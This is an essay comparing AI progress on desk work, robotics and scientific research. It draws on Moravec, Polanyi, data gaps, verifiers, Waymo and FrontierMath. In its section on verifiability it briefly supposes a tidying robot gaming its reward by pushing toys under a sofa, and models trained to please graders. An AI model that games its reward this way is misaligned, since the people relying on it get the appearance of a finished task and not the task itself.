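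In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says it expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. But neither METR's software tasks nor Zhou and colleagues' questions involve handling objects, so the evidence for the widest gap, between desk work and physical work, still comes from separate trials like Figure's. A direct test would take a random sample of O*NET's tasks, record how much training and time people need for each, and have both language models and robots attempt them.

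## Explanations from evolution and tacit knowledge

The two best-known explanations of the gap between desk work and physical work predate today's language models and household robots by decades. Moravec thought that evolution had made seeing and moving feel much easier than they are. The other explanation, which economists took from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, is that people cannot program a computer to do a task if they cannot explain how they do it themselves.

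### Moravec's argument from evolution

In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode a billion years of experience of surviving in the world, whereas abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. In a passage that Narayanan quotes in AI as Normal Technology, he calls people "prodigious olympians in perceptual and motor areas" who make difficult things look easy. His argument runs as follows:

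1. Natural selection has improved seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, but has had very little time to improve abstract reasoning.
2. The longer selection has worked on a skill, the better people are at it and the less effort it takes.
3. People judge how difficult a task is by how much effort it takes them.
4. They therefore underestimate how hard it is to build a machine that sees and moves, and overestimate how hard it is to build one that reasons.

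This explains very well why the robots of the 1970s surprised the people who built them. But practice also makes skills effortless, so an effortless skill is not necessarily old in evolutionary terms. A literate adult can hardly look at a word without reading it, although writing is only about 5,000 years old.

"Difficult" can mean that a task needs a great deal of computation, or that people do it so well that a machine has a high standard to reach. Engineers would have matched human walking long ago if people were as bad at it as they are at multiplication. Moravec believed that seeing and moving are difficult in both senses.

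### A brain measured in instructions

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) also estimated the amount of computation that people don't notice. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signalling an edge or a movement at one spot roughly ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000,000 × 100 × 10, or a billion, instructions a second. He took the whole brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second.

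The estimate is very rough. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that his figure was one trillion in the 1970s and ten trillion in the 1980s, when he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons, and that it rose to 100 trillion when he scaled by volume instead. He also seems to have underestimated the retina's size, describing it as less than a centimetre square when its area is about 11 square centimetres. Using the correct area and his thickness of half a millimetre, the brain is only about 2,700 times as large as the retina, which lowers the estimate to about three trillion.

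Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second were equivalent to about three trillion instructions a second, or a thirtieth of his estimate. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, but nobody had measured that fraction. The desktop program that beat Kramnik in 2006 examined only about 8 million positions a second, which by the same reasoning would mean that a world champion applies about an 800th of his brain's power to chess.

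Still, Moravec's computing estimate explains the robot vacuum cleaner better than evolutionary age does. Avoiding obstacles is among the oldest animal skills, so on age alone it should have been one of the last that machines acquired. On Moravec's scale, a robot that runs 100 million instructions a second is equivalent to a housefly, which has about 100,000 neurons and can navigate a living room.

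Moravec used the same scale to explain the slow progress of AI. From 1960 to 1990, the computers available to a typical AI project stayed at about a million instructions a second, because researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. McCarthy, who supervised Moravec at Stanford, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. When robotics researchers got computers a hundred times faster in the 1990s, their robots began to drive long distances.

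Moravec pictured human skills as a landscape that computing power was slowly flooding. Arithmetic was in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and walking, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected home computers to match the brain before 2030 and the water to cover the peaks by about 2050.

The hardware forecast has held up well. A gaming graphics card costing about $2,000 can now do around 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second. Erdil estimates that the brain does between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶, about the same as an H100, an AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. If computing power had been the only obstacle, robots should by now handle objects about as well as people do. The robot's body isn't the main obstacle either, since a person operating the Mobile ALOHA robot by remote control could cook a three-course meal.

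The estimate may be too low. Moravec accepted that his figure was probably too small to simulate real neurons. It assumed very efficient programs that did the same work, which nobody has written and a faster computer doesn't supply. The economist Robin Hanson raised a related objection in 1998. Moravec's examples of progress, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many researchers had avoided because the work needed fast computers. Those researchers had picked problems where a lack of knowledge seemed to be the obstacle, and Hanson saw no reason why faster computers should solve them. Moravec replied that human intuition needs enormous amounts of both computation and "accumulated knowledge". This is a large concession, since a computer as fast as the brain could still lack most of what the brain has learned.

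### Erdil's revision

Erdil keeps the evolutionary explanation but argues that a skill's age alone does not explain how hard it is to automate. Basic communication is old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people can talk. His version starts from how much information evolution could have passed on.

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, which takes two bits to store, so the genome holds about 750 megabytes. (Erdil gives 400, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.) The brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons. Storing the strength of each in one byte would take 100 terabytes, more than 130,000 times the genome's capacity. Erdil concludes that evolution could have shaped only the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts. In machine-learning terms, the network's design and training algorithm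 evolved, and the training happens during each person's life.

Erdil then estimates how much computation that training takes. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, a brain performs 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations in its first billion seconds, or about 30 years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which also learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Today's largest models therefore match or exceed the brain in computation and greatly exceed it in data. Erdil argues that the brain must have a better way of learning the tasks on which these models still do worse.

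Erdil expects the brain to have this advantage only in skills that are old and made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication is old, but being good at it is of little use to an animal surrounded by others that are bad at it. Abstract reasoning is too new. Where the brain has no special advantage, developers can make up for a poorer learning method with more data. Erdil uses this to explain why fluent chatbots arrived before household robots.

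The genome argument overlooks the possibility that genes encode a recipe for growing useful circuits. A list of 100 trillion arbitrary numbers won't fit in 750 megabytes, but such a recipe might, just as a short program can draw an intricate pattern. A foal, whose genome is about the size of ours, walks within hours of birth, so it can't have learned much about walking from experience. If people also inherit part of their skill at seeing and moving, the work that went into that skill includes millions of years of evolution as well as 30 years of learning. Erdil's 10²⁵ operations would then understate what it takes to produce such a skill from scratch.

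### Using differences between people to predict automation

Erdil also proposes a rule of thumb for predicting which tasks machines will take over first. Selection tends to reduce differences in skills that matter greatly for survival. He writes that genes don't make anyone's metabolism ten times as efficient as someone else's, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. When people have had equal training, a large gap between the typical person and the best therefore suggests that evolution has not optimised the skill and that machines will acquire it early. Schaal's "performance variance" measure uses the same idea.

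Chess and towel folding fit the rule at opposite extremes. Carlsen's chess rating is around 2840, so a casual player rated 1200 can expect to score about one point in 12,600 games against him, and chess was among the first expert skills in which machines beat every human. Most adults are about equally good at folding towels, and Helix 2.5 folded four towels in only 62% of its runs.

Reading printed letters is an exception to the pattern that machines are late to learn tasks at which people differ little. Literate adults hardly differ at it, yet Moravec notes that software could read most printed and typewritten text by the end of the 1980s. People may differ little at a task because it is so easy that everyone reaches the maximum, as with noughts and crosses.

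Football is a counterexample in the opposite direction. The best players are vastly better than the typical person, and large gaps remain even among children who have trained at the same academy for years. The rule therefore predicts early automation, yet robots are nowhere near professional level. People can differ enormously even in skills that evolution has had a very long time to improve, such as the running, balancing and aiming that largely make up football.

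The size of the gap also depends on what you measure. The world record for 100 metres is 9.58 seconds, and a fit amateur might take 14, so the champion is about one and a half times as fast. But he would win every race, just as Carlsen would win nearly every game. Erdil measures none of these differences and describes the rule as one signal among many. It's a weak one, since it clearly fails in two of the four cases.

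### Knowing more than we can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that people use without being able to state it as rules. For example, people who can ride a bicycle cannot explain it fully enough for a child to ride without practice.

Economists used the idea to explain which jobs computers change. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) argued that computers replace workers in tasks that follow explicit rules and assist them in problem-solving and complex communication. Autor coined the name "Polanyi's paradox" in a 2014 paper. He argued that a programmer has to tell the computer every step of a task, so nobody can write programs for the many things people do without knowing the steps.

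Levy and Murnane (2005), in *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands*, ranked tasks by how hard they were to program. A check-in machine can issue a boarding pass by following written rules. Lenders' software can predict whether a borrower will default by putting fourteen items from the application into a formula that statisticians have fitted to past loans. Levy and Murnane thought that nobody could express the hardest tasks, such as writing a legal brief or turning a truck left across oncoming traffic, as either rules or a formula of this kind.

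The economists rank an expert task next to an everyday one, which is inconsistent with Moravec's argument. They argue that a task's difficulty for computers depends on whether people can state the method, regardless of how old the skill is in evolutionary terms. Autor used this to explain why well-paid professional work and low-paid manual work had both grown while many middle-wage office and factory jobs had disappeared.

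Tacit knowledge also helps explain why hand-written programs acquired expertise before common sense. People learn expert work partly from lectures and textbooks, so some of it already exists in words, and the physicians who worked on MYCIN could supply more when a programmer asked. People learn common sense without lessons, so nobody has needed to write it down. Levy and Murnane give the example of a janitor who enters an unfamiliar room and sees a chair. The image on his retina could come from a four-foot chair ten feet away or a forty-foot chair a hundred feet away. He can rule out the second because he knows chairs aren't forty feet high, but he would never think to tell anyone this.

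### Turning left without rules

Training on examples gets round this difficulty because people only have to supply the right answers, not explain them. Engineers can train a network to recognise cats by labelling photographs, without defining what a cat looks like. Go players often can't explain why a position seems good, but AlphaGo learned to judge positions from the results of games. A teleoperator can likewise show a robot how far to close its gripper around a cup without putting it into words. The knowledge is still tacit after training, since engineers can't read a clear rule from the weights either, but a computer can now use it.

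Levy and Murnane counted neural networks as a kind of rule, but they underestimated how far the method would go. Driving is the clearest case. They gave two reasons why a left turn against traffic was hard to automate. A computer could not easily represent everything the driver sees, hears and feels through the pedals and steering wheel. Even if it could, nobody could state the rules for acting on that information. But driverless cars and trucks now use public roads, as Narayanan points out in AI as Normal Technology.

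Levy and Murnane had added "at least today", so they didn't claim that computers would never drive. But their reasoning was wrong as well as their timing, because self-driving cars now turn left even though nobody has ever put a driver's tacit knowledge of left turns fully into words. Language models now draft legal briefs too, though nobody has listed the rules for a convincing one. Autor was more cautious in 2014, when he discussed machine learning as a possible way around Polanyi's paradox but doubted how far it would go.

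Tacit knowledge therefore explains the record of expert systems and Cyc much better than it explains the present gap between expert tasks and common sense. A skill that people can't put into words can still be slow to automate if nobody has recorded enough examples of it, but the obstacle is then the lack of examples.

### An old skill that machines learned quickly

Animals have recognised food and predators by sight for hundreds of millions of years, so Moravec's argument implies that image recognition should be very hard for machines. It was very hard until 2012. In the annual ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories matched the main object in a photograph. The best program's error rate was about 26% in 2011, 15% in 2012 and under 4% in 2015, compared with about 5% for a person who had practised the task. Narayanan adds that researchers had worked out most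 of the ideas behind these programs in the 1980s, before *Mind Children* came out. The ideas succeeded only once someone ran them on graphics chips.

This delay supports Moravec's argument about computing power, because the same basic ideas worked once the hardware was fast enough. The order also fits his argument, since machines could do calculus half a century before they could recognise objects.

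A defender of the evolutionary argument could also reply that labelling photographs is only a small part of seeing. Animals use their eyes to decide where to put their feet, and none had to tell apart the contest's 120 or so breeds of dog. This reply has some merit, since robots that can identify a glass still have trouble picking it up. But if defenders drop every example that machines master, as Narayanan complains, no result could contradict their theory.

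Image recognition is consistent with the claim that machines acquire evolutionarily old skills late, but it shows that they can acquire them quickly. Narayanan concludes that robotics could have a similar breakthrough, and that its difficulty so far is no reason to assume that people will have decades to prepare.

### Whether reasoning can stand alone

Narayanan's other objection is that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without knowledge of seeing and moving. Moravec called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and said that it works only because this much older knowledge supports it. If Narayanan is right, the programmers Moravec had in mind, such as those who wrote the 1970s block-stacking planner STRIPS, had automated only the small part of reasoning that needs no knowledge of the world.

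Language models are a partial answer to this. They solve medical and programming problems far more varied than stacking blocks, with no experience of walking or picking things up. A machine evidently doesn't have to master the older skills before it can reason about a wide range of subjects.

But people with bodies wrote the text that these models learned from, and it often mentions spilled drinks, heavy boxes and wet floors. The models may therefore have acquired some of the older knowledge second-hand. That would also fit their erratic answers to the car-wash question, since a model could have the relevant fact and still fail to use it. If so, Narayanan may be right that reasoning depends on knowledge of the physical world, even though a machine can get much of that knowledge by reading.

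## Explanations from data, feedback and open surroundings

Some roboticists and AI researchers attribute the gap between AI's performance at desk work and at housework to differences in how machines learn, rather than to the age of the human skills involved. For example, people have written about spilled drinks for centuries, and language models have learned from much of that writing, but nobody has kept a comparable record of the hand movements that keep a drink from spilling.

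### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, quantified the difference in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025). He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. To calculate this, he converted tokens, the small pieces of text and images that a model processes, into human reading and viewing time.

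In The Robot Report's interview *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he gives the same figure for text alone. That is about right, since Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. Somebody reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would need about 87,000 years to finish.

The largest collection of robot demonstrations Goldberg knew of in 2025 held about one year of camera images paired with motor commands. Teleoperation adds to the total slowly, because an operator who works for eight hours produces eight hours of data. At one year of data per year, robots would catch up in 100,000 years, though companies can shorten that by hiring more operators.

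Other sources of motor data have their own problems. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but working out the exact movements of fingers in three dimensions from flat images is very hard. Simulators can produce unlimited motor data, but they are unreliable for tasks that involve handling objects. Friction depends on microscopic details of a surface, and an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass or drops it.

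Goldberg would rather use robots for narrow jobs and collect data as they work. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. That is far more than the one-year collection, but it covers only package handling.

The data gap alone doesn't explain why robots are clumsy. A four-year-old can pick up a glass after only four years of experience, so the gap matters only because, as Erdil argued, the brain has a better way of learning such skills than today's neural networks do.

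### What a video leaves out

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, doubts that more video would help much. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he points out that engineers already had good ways to record the signal when machine learning succeeded at speech recognition, image labelling and language modelling. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs, cameras had long captured what a viewer needs, and writing had stored language for thousands of years. But nobody has a technology that can record, store and play back touch, so a video of a hand at work omits much of the information the person is using.

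Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she failed several times to pick up a match and took about four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including around 1,000 in each fingertip.

The experiment shows how much people rely on touch, but not that machines need it. The woman had learned to light matches with feeling in her fingers and then suddenly lost that feeling, whereas a robot could learn from the start to use other senses. People also managed to cook using Mobile ALOHA with almost no sense of touch from the robot's grippers. When a reader made a similar point about other senses, Brooks replied that he didn't object to other sensors, only to relying on ordinary cameras.

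Language models are an awkward precedent for Brooks too. Many researchers had expected a machine to need experience of the world to use language well, and he admits he was among those surprised.

Folding towels is a poor test of Brooks's argument. He quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, who points out that a robot can fold a towel with a simple pinch grip, little force and a precision of one to three centimetres, and can see whether it is holding the cloth. Brooks could therefore be right even though Helix 2.5 got better at folding towels after pretraining on recordings of people. Holson's harder tests include hanging up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out, and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand.

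Figure used to rely on cameras alone, but its Helix 02 robot also has fingertip sensors. The company says they can detect a force of three grams, about the weight of a paperclip. Figure has released videos of the robot taking a single pill from an organiser and pushing exactly 5 ml out of a syringe. It gave no success rates, so the videos show only that the robot can do these tasks sometimes.

### Five years of video a day

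Figure is also trying to close the data gap directly, by paying people to film themselves doing chores and other work. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that its app receives 30 minutes of video every second, which comes to about 4.9 years of video a day. This is plausible, since it amounts to roughly an hour a day for each of the app's 44,000 weekly users. At that rate, Figure would collect 100,000 years of video in a little over 55 years, or in less than seven months if it reached its goal of growing a hundredfold.

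This calculation gives a sense of scale, but the two quantities aren't equivalent. Goldberg's estimate is the time it would take to read the text and view the images that developers used in training. Figure's total counts uploads, some of which the company discards because they are poor, fraudulent or too similar to earlier ones. The videos also contain no motor commands or record of force, the data Goldberg says robots lack, so a robot has to work out how to produce the same result with a different hand.

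A robot may also learn much less from an hour of video than a language model learns from an hour's reading. According to Figure, every 1,000 hours of Index covers 116 places, an average of more than eight hours in each. Much of the footage from each place presumably shows the same sink or bed.

Nobody knows how much data a household robot needs. Goldberg expects it to need more than a language model, because he thinks physical skills are more complex. The robot might need less, since its network can start with what it has learned from the web and only has to learn movement.

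### Sixty-four attempts at a proof

A system that can practise needs fewer examples from people. AlphaZero learned Go this way, without any human games. But a system can learn from practice only if it can find out how well it did, which requires a *verifier*, an easy and reliable way to check whether an answer or action was right.

Suppose a language model makes 64 attempts to prove one theorem in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. Four attempts succeed and get a reward of 1. The other 60 get 0, so the average reward is 4/64, or 0.0625. A common training method subtracts this average from each reward, which leaves +0.9375 for each success and −0.0625 for each failure. It then adjusts the network's weights to make the steps in the successful proofs more likely and those in the failed ones slightly less likely. In the next round, perhaps ten attempts succeed, without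 anyone having to show the model a correct proof.

If all 64 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of proving the theorem on each attempt has about a 6% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts (1 − 0.999⁶⁴). Developers therefore look for problems that are hard for the model but that it can sometimes solve.

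Even a successful attempt provides little information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that an early version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from a mathematics contest. At that length, 64 attempts would take 768,000 tokens, and each would yield a single yes or no. This is tolerable because the attempts need only computing time and can run side by side, and such training has made current models good enough to prove new theorems.

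A robot that practised tidying a room in the same way would be far slower. If each attempt took five minutes and somebody needed another five to mess up the room again, 64 attempts would take almost 11 hours.

### Legal arguments and untidy rooms

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, based a general forecast on this in *Verifiability* (2025). He argues that traditional software easily automates what people can specify, while neural networks easily automate what people can verify. The first claim is much the same as Levy and Murnane's argument about rules. For the second, Karpathy says the system must be able to start again, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each one. He expects slower progress where these conditions are missing, including in tasks that combine knowledge of the world with common sense.

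Jason Wei, who worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, proposed a similar "verifier's law" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), which says that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. For Wei, a task is easy to verify when people agree on what a good answer is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the check closely tracks quality and can rank answers instead of only passing or failing them. People can sometimes make a task easier to check by preparing in advance, for example by writing tests for a computer program. Other checks are unavoidably slow. Finding out whether a diet is healthy takes years, even though anyone can invent one in a minute.

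Legal arguments and untidy rooms are both hard to practise on, for nearly opposite reasons.

| Task | Examples to imitate | Cost of a new attempt | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning at Go | Plentiful | Computing time | The rules decide who won |
| Proving a theorem in Lean | Fairly few | Computing time | A program checks every step |
| Writing a legal argument | Plentiful | Computing time | A ruling takes months, and judges disagree |
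| Tidying a room | Few with a robot's movements | Minutes, and perhaps a broken vase | A glance usually suffices |

A model can write a thousand legal arguments overnight, but a court will rule on at most one of them. Even that ruling is a noisy signal, because a good argument may lose on the facts. Developers can have lawyers or another model grade the arguments, but training then rewards whatever impresses the graders. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan suspects that this lack of verifiers, rather than anything about human biology, limits machines' reasoning in open domains. Language models can still draft decent briefs because they have many examples to imitate. On this account, though, they shouldn't surpass the best lawyers as quickly as AlphaZero surpassed the best Go players.

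Checking the result is the easy part of training a robot to tidy, although it isn't trivial. If the robot earned a reward whenever a camera detected no toys on the carpet, it would also earn one for pushing them under the sofa. If the camera counted the objects in the basket instead, the robot would earn a reward for adding a full mug. A complete check would require much of the common sense that the robot is supposed to learn.

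Wei's main evidence for his law is that AI has solved most of the tests researchers have proposed, and that most of those tests are easy to verify. But he notes that a test that is hard to verify would be unlikely to become popular. His sample therefore has the same kind of selection problem that Narayanan found in Moravec's paradox.

The BEHAVIOR Challenge shows that tasks can be hard to automate even with a verifier. Software checks whether the simulated robot has reached its goal, and teams can restart a task as often as they like, yet the 2025 winner completed only 12.4% of tasks. Wei could reply that attempts are long and rarely succeed, so a robot seldom earns the full reward, like the model that fails all 64 proofs.

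Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that a system needs to act in a world with consistent rules and see the consequences, but that this world can be digital, so the system doesn't need a body. They concede that physical intuition, which most housework requires, may need a body, and that in practice digital worlds carry much less information than the real one.

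### Waymo's seventeen years

In an open domain, even a system with good data and a clear goal will keep encountering situations that nobody prepared it for. Driving is the best-documented case, because Waymo has worked on it since starting as a Google project in 2009.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of strange event on the road, such as a mattress falling off a lorry or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and each happens on average once every million miles. Somebody who drives 12,000 miles a year would expect to meet any particular kind once in 83 years, but would meet an event of some kind about every 1,000 miles. Engineers therefore can't ignore such events, but a small fleet would give them few examples of each kind.

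Mistakes can also do more harm in open surroundings. AlphaZero could lose millions of games without hurting anyone, but a car can't safely learn about pedestrians by trial and error. Waymo's cars therefore spent years on the road with a person ready to take over, and the company didn't report its first million miles with nobody at the wheel until early 2023 (Waymo, 2023).

Liberal.gr's *Waymo* reports that the company's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, and Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) puts the service in 15 American cities by October. Waymo has reported driving more than four million miles a week. At that rate, its first million miles would have taken under two days. In the example above, a fleet driving that far would meet each kind of strange event about four times a week. Goldberg calls this a "data flywheel", in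 which working robots collect data that improves them, which lets them take on more work.

Waymo's cars seem to drive safely. The company says that over 270 million miles, up to June 2026, they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same five metropolitan areas. These are the company's own figures, though some of its earlier research has passed peer review. They cover too few miles to show how the cars compare on deaths alone, because American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles and so would have caused only about three over that distance.

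Waymo succeeded partly by making the domain less open. Its cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The company expands area by area, and *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes one such expansion. When a car encounters something unfamiliar, it can request guidance from a remote worker. The cars still cannot handle some situations. San Francisco's police and firefighters have occasionally had to deal with stalled cars, and federal investigators have looked into how the cars behave around school buses.

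All this is expensive. In *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, Hong (2026) reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. The division has other businesses, so not all of the loss is Waymo's.

Waymo's example is encouraging for household robots because it shows that engineers can master an open domain without listing everything that might happen in it. But its methods transfer badly to homes. A street map serves thousands of passengers, whereas a kitchen map would serve one family and go out of date as they moved things. A car can usually stop when its software can't interpret a situation, but stopping doesn't remove the danger when a robot is holding a pan of hot oil. Most importantly, household robots must constantly handle objects, while cars are meant to avoid touching them.

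### Walking before folding

Walking and folding cloth are a good test of these explanations against Moravec's. Animals have walked on legs for more than 350 million years, while grasping hands are tens of millions of years old and cloth is far more recent. If a skill's age determined how hard it was to automate, robots should have learned to fold towels well before they learned to walk.

Figure trained the part of Helix 02 that controls walking and balance entirely in simulation, running more than 200,000 copies of the simulated world at once. If each copy ran no faster than real time, together they would produce 100,000 years of practice in six months. The training randomly varied the physical conditions so that the real world would be one more variation. The resulting network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code and runs on real robots. But Helix 2.5 folded four towels in only 62%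 of its runs in unfamiliar homes.

The explanation from data and feedback predicts this order. A simulated robot can fall over a million times without damage, and software can detect each fall immediately. The contact between a foot and the floor is also fairly simple, so a controller that works across many levels of simulated friction usually works on a real floor. A towel is harder to simulate well because it can bend anywhere and slide against itself, so movements that work in simulation may fail on a real towel. Goldberg makes the same distinction, placing walking, flying and backflips among the tasks for which simulation works.

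The same causes fit other cases that the evolutionary account does not easily explain. Chess has a perfect verifier, and language models had the web to learn from. A robot vacuum cleaner needs neither a perfect verifier nor that much data, because engineers can write most of its rules by hand and bumping into a chair does no harm.

One reply from defenders of the evolutionary account is that Helix 02 didn't learn to walk from nothing. Its training rewarded it for following more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement, so Figure was copying a way of moving that evolution had already found. This is true of Helix 02 but not of all walking robots. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues at ETH Zurich trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes, without recordings of animals, and the skill transferred to a real robot.

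A better reply is that robots can now walk on two legs but still don't match people at this ancient skill. Brooks explains that human legs are springy and store energy in their tendons, while humanoid robots are stiff and keep their balance with powerful motors. When such a robot falls, its legs can swing hard enough to injure someone, so he advises staying at least three metres from a full-size one. Doubling a robot's height makes it about eight times as heavy, so small robots that seem harmless are a poor guide to the danger of full-size ones.

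Brooks also describes simple mechanical walkers that can walk down a gentle slope with no motor or computer. Much of the skill of walking may therefore lie in the shape of the legs, which evolved over time and which engineers can copy. That would explain why walking, an old skill, needs less computation than its age suggests, but it would also make age a poor guide to how much a machine has to learn.

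Evolution explains why a child needs so few examples, which the data gap leaves unexplained. It is much less useful for predicting which physical skill machines will learn next. A better predictor is whether engineers can simulate the task accurately or record enough of it. If they manage this for cloth and robots still can't fold towels reliably, that will be strong evidence against the explanation from data and feedback.

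## How much of scientific research has been automated

A research project combines several kinds of work, and AI has advanced at very different speeds on each. A team studying a disease has to choose a question, read what others have published, propose an explanation, calculate what follows from it, run experiments, judge the results and write them up. A computer can check some of this work in seconds, while other parts take months at a laboratory bench.

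### Predicting the shapes of proteins

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, is probably the best-known specialised AI system in science. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids, often within minutes.

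Its main test was CASP14, the fourteenth round of a contest that biologists have held every two years since 1994. Laboratories supply proteins whose shapes they have measured but not published. Contestants receive only the amino-acid sequences, and independent assessors compare their predictions with the measurements.

The main score is the average of four percentages: the shares of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, about the width of a hydrogen atom.) For example, shares of 80%, 93%, 98% and 99% give a score of 92.5. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4, and the contest's organisers consider a score of about 90 comparable with laboratory measurement. On the hardest proteins, its median was 87, whereas the best entries had scored about 40 on such proteins in 2016 and just under 60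 in 2018.

AlphaFold 2 depended on decades of other people's laboratory work. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 measured protein structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971. The archive's managers estimate that measuring a structure costs $100,000 on average, which would put the cost of the training data at about $17 billion. The field also had CASP, a structure-prediction contest that had provided a fixed task, an agreed score and blind testing for 26 years. Few other problems in biology have all of these.

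AlphaFold 2 does only one step of the research, predicting a protein's shape. Biologists still decide which proteins to study, and they can't tell from a predicted shape whether a drug that fits the protein will help a patient.

### From exam questions to open problems

General models have made their most striking progress in mathematics, where a program can check a proof and so reward a model's successful attempts. FrontierMath measures this progress with difficult problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Each problem has a definite answer that software can check. The 50 hardest, called Tier 4, can take specialists weeks to solve.

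After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled 127 runs by various models and found that together they had solved 165 of the 290 problems in the easier tiers. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest tier, was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported, and Epoch declared the test saturated.

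The two Tier 4 scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch released a new version of FrontierMath that corrected errors in 42% of all problems and had only 43 Tier 4 problems. But the corrections explain little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect model would have scored 58%.

Every Tier 4 problem already had a known answer, whereas researchers work on problems that nobody has solved. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a catalogue of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996. In August 2026, 652 of them were still open, and Bloom picked the 68 that seemed hardest and most interesting. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300, and accepted only proofs or disproofs in Lean.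 GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra's total rose to five solved problems after Epoch let it make further attempts with larger budgets. This cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved, though no successful attempt cost more than $1,384. Nearly all the money went on failed attempts, because nobody could tell beforehand which problems Astra could solve.

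The Lean requirement makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture with an 18-page proof. The later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long because it had to derive a deep result that the written proof could cite.

By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to the running list in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many came from a single release by OpenAI.

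### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), so it claimed results on about 9% of them. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI did not publish a list of the problems the model failed to solve. That list would have helped mathematicians work out what the model can't do.

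Software has checked fewer than half of the results. The Hindustan Times article reported that 127 problems, about a third of the total, had Lean proofs. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) put the share at about 42% of the main results. The first figure counts problems and the second counts main results, and OpenAI had also said it would keep adding Lean proofs.

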